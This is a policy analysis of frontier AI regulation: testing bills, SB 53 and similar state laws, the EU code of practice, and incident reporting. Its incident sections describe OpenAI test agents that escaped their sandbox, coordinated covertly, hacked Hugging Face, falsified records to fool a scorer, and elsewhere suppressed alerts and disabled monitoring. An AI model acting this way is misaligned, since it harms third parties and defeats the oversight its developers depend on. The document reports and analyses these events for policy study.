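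The objection about haste is weaker as an argument against testing in principle, because Republicans were considering similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, which goes further than a 45-day wait. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by late September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote on the day of Cruz's objection that models should undergo mandatory testing before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed a compulsory program run by the Energy Department, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The disagreement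 seems to be more about who should test new models and whether states keep their own laws than about whether the government should see the models.

### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. It has no legislative text and sets no waiting period. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under the framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report incidents. The standards would cover models with open weights and agents that escape their testing environments.

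An aide said government experts could test for nuclear and biological weapons risks, where the tests themselves involve secrets, while outside firms could test whether agents deceive their operators. Dividing the work this way makes better use of scarce staff than asking one agency to do everything.

Continuous testing also fits the way developers work. They update models and attach new tools to them after release, so a test in September may reveal little about the product in December. A bill could also extend continuous testing to models that developers use internally but have not released. The framework suggests this when it calls for heightened review of systems capable of improving themselves, but it leaves a future bill to decide when testing should start.

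The framework also leaves enforcement open. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Without them, a developer could keep making excuses to avoid continuous testing. Cantwell's position had changed considerably since February, when she co-sponsored the Senate bill that would have the US center develop voluntary testing standards. The Democrats' victory in the November elections put her in line to chair the committee from January 2027, which gives the framework better prospects than a minority party's plan usually has.

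### What a 45-day wait would mean

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 21 days apart. The waiting period in Warner's September bill is more than twice that long. Whether it would have prevented this schedule depends on when each model was ready for testing.

For Opus 5.5 to come out on 22 September, Anthropic would have had to hand it over by the dates below.

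| Proposal | Days before release | Latest date for access |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | 21 | 1 September |
| Trump's executive order (voluntary, full period) | 30 | 23 August |
| Warner's September bill | 45 | 8 August |
| Earlier draft of the executive order | 90 | 24 June |

If Opus 5.5 was essentially finished by 8 August, a 45-day rule would not have delayed it, because testing could have run alongside Anthropic's own preparations. If Anthropic could not have shared the model until 1 September, the earliest release date would have been 16 October, 24 days later than the actual one. In the extreme case, where the model was finished only on the day of its release, the rule would have delayed it by the full 45 days, to 6 November.

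Under the same rule, the developer would have had to send Mythos 5.1 to the board by 18 July. The two waiting periods would have overlapped for 24 days, from 8 August to 1 September. A developer could therefore release models more often than every 45 days, provided the board can test several at once. If the board could test only one at a time and took the full 45 days for each, it would test about eight a year, while a developer releasing a model every 21 days would send it about 17.

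Other developers' models would add to the board's work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on the same day as Opus 5.5, so if the bill covered them too, the board would have had four models from two companies to test during those 24 days. Belfield argued in 2024 that regulation would be a light burden, partly because only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Releases are now much more frequent than that, though some may share a training run. A board with a legal right to every new model would need many more testers than the US center has, or a rule letting minor updates through with a shorter check.

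Developers also tend to change a model until shortly before release. Restarting the 45-day wait after every change would lead them to delay repairs that the tests had shown to be necessary, but never restarting it would let a company submit a harmless early version and release something quite different. A sensible rule would allow fixes during the wait but require new tests when the model's abilities change substantially. Someone would have to judge which changes are substantial, and the developer would have an interest in calling them minor.

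### What compulsion gains and what it could cost

The best argument for compulsion is that it covers developers that refuse voluntary testing. If AISI had had a legal right to test, and Anthropic had obeyed, AISI would not have had to rely on Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. A law also sets when testers get access and for how long. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can offer three days with a nearly finished product and still say that outsiders tested it. Britain would have these advantages only when American law and policy allowed the companies to comply.

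Developers might give only the cooperation that the law spells out. The July bill's list of weights and software would give the NSA more than AISI usually needs in one respect, since anyone holding the weights can run the model with its built-in refusals removed. But the list leaves out much of what AISI found useful, including details of the safeguards around the model in the finished product, and it doesn't provide for an engineer to answer testers' questions. Drafters can add documents and safeguard details to the list more easily than they can require developers to be helpful. The European practice of talking to developers before compelling them may preserve some of that helpfulness.

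Compulsory testing also creates new places where secrets could leak. ArcaMax reports that NetChoice, an American technology industry group, objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier House bill because they could expose trade secrets. An industry group can be expected to resist sharing data, but the worry is sound when the data are a model's weights, because anyone who steals them has the model. Even the NSA has lost dangerous software. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, which criminals and foreign states then used in attacks around the world. AISI began to uncover its own July 2026 incident when its security staff saw data leaving a testing system.

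A legislature can reduce this risk by giving testers access to a model on the developer's computers instead of a copy. But the developer can then watch what the testers ask, and could train its next model to pass the same questions. A sealed environment that neither side controls alone would be better, though it would take time and money to build. For most tests, access on the developer's computers, with strict limits on what the company may record, seems safer than sending the weights to a government agency for every release.

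Another drawback of a long wait is that it would only delay release. The public would be protected from the model a little longer, but the company's own staff and agents could keep using it during those 45 days. If the main danger lies in internal deployment, a legislature would do more good by giving inspectors access when that use begins than by lengthening the wait.

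## Duties to publish safety frameworks and test results

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they manage severe risks, and to follow it. The act also creates a legal duty to publish the results of safety evaluations. Companies had voluntarily promised to publish both, but often failed to do so. The act covers models that a company uses only internally, but it gives no official the right to examine them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

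### Following a developer through SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains a model large enough for the act to cover. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

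The framework must cover ten subjects. It must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, applies safeguards once a model reaches them, reviews the thresholds and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively itself, and uses outside evaluators. On security, it must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe the standards the company follows, its internal governance, and how it updates the framework.

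The act names these subjects but not the standards a framework must meet, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after the act passed. A company that never uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Frameworks already varied a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found differences in how companies define thresholds, how often they test, and whether they promise to delete a dangerous model's weights or only to pause development. SB 53 allows all of these choices, but the words "comply with" make the company's choice binding. A company breaks the law if it promises safeguards for models above a certain threshold and then releases such a model without them.

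Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

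Google published its system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model, which SB 53's same-day rule would probably have prohibited. Google called the public release experimental, but that would probably not qualify it for an exemption, because SB 53 exempts a release only if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries, so the public may never see them.

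The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material", and it lets a company change its practice before explaining why.

A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

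No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Both rules exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. This is easier to enforce than a general ban on deceiving consumers, because a court can compare the statement with the specific text of the framework.

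### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, although she objected that its obligations were broad and lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act uses SB 53's revenue test for large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as substantially modeled on the other two.

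| | Start dates | Main differences from California |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Developers must file disclosures with the state; the Department of Financial Services can write further rules |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 for disclosures to the state; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | An independent outside party must audit a large developer's compliance every year; companies have more duties to provide internal channels for whistleblowers |

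Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws create a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they create a de facto one, because developers offer their models in all three states and will want one way of complying. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the publication duties better, since a framework written for California should need few changes for the other two states. The Illinois audit is the main exception. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on publishing frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

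### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists them as weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's list does not include manipulation.

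Companies do not have to sign the code. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, while other companies must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Until formal European standards exist, companies may rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that they fell short. Article 55 of the AI Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow those standards, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) overstates the benefit of following the code when it uses that term.

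By August 2025, when the developers' duties began, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to comply with the act. None of the leading Chinese developers signed the code.

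Signatories send the AI Office their full framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a report on its risks and safeguards. They review the framework at least every 12 months and send the office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). They only have to publish summaries, without sensitive commercial information, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

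Companies can describe a weak safeguard in a full report to officials, but would have to leave it out of a public report because attackers could exploit it. However, independent researchers can't check a report that only officials can read. Under California's law, the public sees more than it would if reports went only to officials, but officials see less, because the Office of Emergency Services does not automatically receive the passages that a company has redacted.

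Signing the code does not show that a company is careful. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek and ranked Mistral last. The index grades safety practices, not legal compliance, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Mistral's grade is therefore better evidence about the code as a voluntary promise than about the law behind it.

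### Why California chose disclosure

California first considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required audits and prohibited some releases. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then asked three senior academics and policy experts for advice. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill, but its principles became the basis for SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly calls a "very light-touch approach".

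They argue that companies hold most of the information about how they test and secure their models and obtain their data, and the report finds "systemic opacity in key areas". Customers therefore can't easily choose the safer product, and a company that spends more on safety gets little credit for it. Publication would let customers, competitors and legislators compare companies.

Bommasani and colleagues want developers' published claims to be checked, an approach they call "trust but verify." They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not require outside evaluation or give independent researchers a right to test models. The annual audit in Illinois is closer to the report's approach.

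Disclosure also gives legislators evidence for later laws. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, warns that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. A duty to publish is a light requirement that helps legislators learn more before they choose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

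Disclosure duties look cheapest when compared with licensing. A licensing authority needs testers, a standard of acceptable risk and time to decide, and each mistaken refusal keeps a useful product off the market. A state that requires publication needs a few officials to read the documents and lawyers to pursue violations. The companies' extra costs should also be modest, since Brookings finds that much of SB 53 codifies what large developers already say they do. Disclosure costs less because it lets the company decide whether to release a model, a decision that licensing gives to the state.

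### What publication has produced

Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI replaced its framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53's deadline. But a framework's value depends on whether outsiders can tell what a company has promised and when it changes those promises.

Zhu tested this by collecting every public version of the frameworks published by 12 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The study compares 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traces 710 commitments. It counts a change as material if the change alters what a commitment covers, when it applies, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about it.

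Companies published some account, such as a changelog or a blog post, with eight of the framework revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not identify 252 of them, or 64%. For 134 of those, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For the other 118, it did not mention even the subject. Google DeepMind, for example, had given AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an illustration of one danger threshold. In September 2025 it removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

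Companies were also less likely to report changes that weakened a commitment. Their accounts missed 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since employees who write a changelog may be more interested in the new measures.

These figures depend on judgment. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, using AI models for the first pass and for checks. The models agreed well on which commitments had weakened but less well on whether a company had fully announced a change. If naming the general subject of a change is enough to count, the accounts missed 30% of changes instead of 64%.

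SB 53's duty to justify changes did not obviously help. Accounts omitted 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the duty failed, but it may plausibly have done so because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

xAI's revision of June 2026 is harder to explain. Zhu counts 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no account of the revision at all. SB 53 had by then required a published justification for six months. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the act's "material modification" refers to the framework as a whole, not to single commitments. Still, a framework with 44 substantive changes seems a likely candidate for a justification.

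The study leaves out system cards, so it cannot show whether companies publish the test results that SB 53 requires.

### The first disputes

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as high, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the act requires little more of a company than adopting a safety plan of its choice and being honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

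The dispute was about the wording of a promise that OpenAI had written. Under SB 53, a court could decide what the promise meant, so the argument was no longer only about OpenAI's reputation, but an ambiguous promise would still be easier to defend than a clear one.

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta brought a larger case, suing OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its isolated test environments, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint's opening page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although a claim under the unfair competition law can also rest on breaches of other statutes.

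According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company otherwise answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If so, a prosecutor with subpoena power obtained an important number that OpenAI had not volunteered. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

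Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosure is meant to make companies accountable in this way, but using disclosures against a company may also persuade other companies' lawyers that publishing less is safer.

### Empty documents, secrets and free speech

Critics object that a company can satisfy a duty to publish without disclosing much. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is slightly unfair, because the act also requires companies to carry out their intentions and to summarize test results. But companies have a lot of choice in how they summarize them. When Emmerson and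 colleagues scored 18 models on 19 public tests, the scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they summarized the worst results instead of the average. A developer could honestly report either, and SB 53 doesn't specify which to use.

A state could answer this objection by specifying what a report must contain, such as both the average and the worst result, how many times the company ran a test, and whether the safeguards were on. New York's power to write further rules may allow that without a new law. Companies might optimize for the required measures, so the state would have to revise them regularly.

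Disclosure could also help criminals, if a report explained exactly how testers got past a safeguard, or competitors, if it described training methods. SB 53's exceptions for redaction deal with most of this, and a company can usually report that a test succeeded without publishing the method. The harder problem is that the company decides what to redact. Readers see its explanation but not the missing text, so they can't tell whether the redaction was necessary or was made to avoid embarrassment. The European code partly solves this by giving the AI Office the full framework.

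Companies might also challenge the duty under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make them speak. American courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business disclose plain facts about its product, and stricter when the business must give its views on a contested subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content.

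A model's release date and test results look like facts about a product, so a challenge to SB 53 would probably focus on a company's definition of an unacceptable catastrophe, which looks more like an opinion. California could reply that the risks are weapons and cyberattacks, not lawful speech, and that the act lets each company choose its own thresholds. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

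xAI has already sued over a different California law, which makes companies describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The argument about secrets would be weaker against SB 53, since most large developers, including xAI, had published frameworks before the act required them.

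### Whether binding promises weaken them

SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less. Because a company must keep every promise in its framework, promising more than the law requires adds legal risk without legal benefit. The company can remove that risk by rewriting the promise and publishing a justification within 30 days. Competitors with vaguer frameworks face less risk.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company lowering a stricter promise to match the legal minimum. In its first framework, it promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, the interval in both SB 53 and the European code. In its changelog, it gave the reason as aligning with "regulatory obligations".

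xAI's revision in June 2026 may be another example. The company had promised to release only models that lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. It replaced this with a general commitment to judge whether systemic risks are acceptable, with no number attached. The new wording resembles the European code's, but because xAI published no explanation, its reason is unknown.

If the law had caused a general retreat, the share of changes that weakened commitments should have risen after it took effect. The counts below come from Zhu's data for all 12 pairs of versions, six before 1 January 2026 and six after. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

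| | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes to existing commitments | 144 | 162 |
| Of these, weakened | 113 (78%) | 117 (72%) |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

The share fell slightly, and companies added more than twice as many new commitments as before. This counts against the simplest version of the argument. Companies were already weakening their promises before anyone could enforce them, and Google DeepMind dropped its numerical threshold a week before Newsom signed SB 53. In February 2026, Anthropic blamed competition when it gave up its unilateral commitments to pause.

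The comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect. Companies knew from September 2025 that the act was coming, and the European duties had begun a month earlier, so some revisions in the first column may already reflect the law. Almost half of the new commitments came from a single revision by Meta. That revision also replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models Meta rates as high risk. Many new procedural commitments might not make up for that change, but the count gives a promise to hold a meeting the same weight as a promise to withhold a model.

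Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates SB 53, separately from its Frontier Compliance Framework. If only the compliance document counts as its framework under the law, Anthropic can promise more in the policy without a legal duty to comply with it, although it is still barred from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. This could keep cautious lawyers from weakening ambitious promises, but readers have to work out which promises bind the company. They also cannot check how the compliance document has changed, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

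Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their safety frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its scaling policy, though not of the one that dropped the commitments to pause. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries would have left two unclear. A list would take little effort to produce, but it would only show that a commitment had been weakened. To limit such weakening, a legislature would have to set minimum commitments or require companies to give notice before they weaken one.

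## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

The laws that govern safety frameworks also require developers to report some incidents. These duties already apply in California and the European Union, and will later apply in New York and Illinois. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. California officials concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to them.

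### The parts of a reporting duty

A legislature that wants incident reports must first define an incident. A narrow definition covers only actual harm, such as a death, while a broad one also covers near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed. Reports of near misses give an authority a chance to act early, but they also give it many more reports to read.

The law also has to specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting deadline, since an engineer may see a warning weeks before any manager understands it. A short deadline suits emergencies but produces incomplete reports, so some rules require a brief notice first and a full account later. The authority that receives the reports needs staff who can understand them, and preferably some power to act. Publishing the reports would help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but it could reveal weaknesses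 to attackers or make companies less frank.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
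- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

Only the deception category can cover an event that harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

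The report can be very short. The statute, available at CounselStack, calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. California does not publish the reports, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

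In Europe, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories must update the AI Office while an incident remains unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Senator Mark Warner's September bill would have created a federal reporting duty and required testing before release.

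| | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four categories above | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four categories | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
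| Warner's September bill (not law) | Serious incidents | 30 days; 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. They gained access to five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over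 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the OpenAI technical report published with it give the main dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to a cyber test whose agents were exchanging messages and using a shared system to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
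- **5 July:** After the shared system failed, OpenAI opened a security incident and made repairs. Cyber tests resumed two days later.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **20 July:** After a new alert the day before, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face.
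- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and METR published their reports.

When OpenAI "knew" depends on whose knowledge counts and what they had to know. Some employees knew in May that agents were getting around their limits, and the security staff on call knew in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Nobody at the company seems to have known before 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had stopped the attack on its own. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after someone had alerted the FBI.

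OpenAI told the public only one day after it made the connection. But its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings in May and June. The public learned about those warnings in August. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What each rule would have required

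At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

The act's exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far when it states that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the case was uncertain, partly because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

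METR's August report largely answers that question. The agents extensively researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they were cheating on a test, not deceiving the company. It could also argue that the incident did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. But SB 53 counts cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. The official's conclusion was defensible, but the best evidence against it came 16 days later. A reporting duty is supposed to produce that kind of evidence, but under SB 53 a company may need it to know whether it has to report.

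If the incident qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, SB 53 required a report by 4 August. New York's law would have required one by 23 July, but it wasn't yet in force and has the same uncertain definition.

The European code was the most likely to require a report. OpenAI had signed it, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. If Sol was on the European market, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in fell short of the serious harm described in the AI Act, or that the Act did not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. In any case, the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August.

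Under Warner's bill, the date would have been 19 August, or 23 July if the incident counted as an imminent threat to national security. Whether it did would have been hard to judge, since the attack had already ended.

OpenAI's public announcement came before all of these deadlines, so none of the rules would have brought it forward. Its technical report runs to 38 pages, whereas California requires a few sentences. A law would have made more difference to the warnings in June. If it had covered escapes that harmed nobody and counted time from the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. Even the earlier report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.

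State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 did not require actual harm, but the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe, so lawyers might have had much the same argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger SB 53 either, and that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen the act. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

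### What an invited investigator could not ask

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, unusual access to its records. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, much more than any reporting law would have given an outsider. METR accepted no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

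But OpenAI chose the terms of the investigation. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and it excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded properly to what its staff knew. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR's staff disclosed that they knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

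Attorney General Bonta had the legal power to demand information, and his office served a subpoena on 30 September before suing on 16 November. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the figures come from one side of a lawsuit. Still, the figures suggest that even a company that publishes a good deal may leave out most of its incidents.

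Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, and it defends its response to the incident. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The dispute over foreseeability will probably depend on the May and June warnings, which OpenAI described in its report.

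### Whistleblowers

An authority cannot ask about an incident it does not know of, so a reporting duty depends partly on employees who will report incidents when their company does not. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

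To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

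These protections do not cover contractors, outside evaluators or employees who do not work on safety risks, nor do they cover disclosures to journalists. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation of law to the government, but it may not protect one who reports a dangerous practice that is legal. A safety employee who wanted to warn Bonta about the message board in June would have needed reason to believe that it could contribute to a catastrophe, or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own framework.

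European law is broader in this respect. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger, it also protects people who go to the press.

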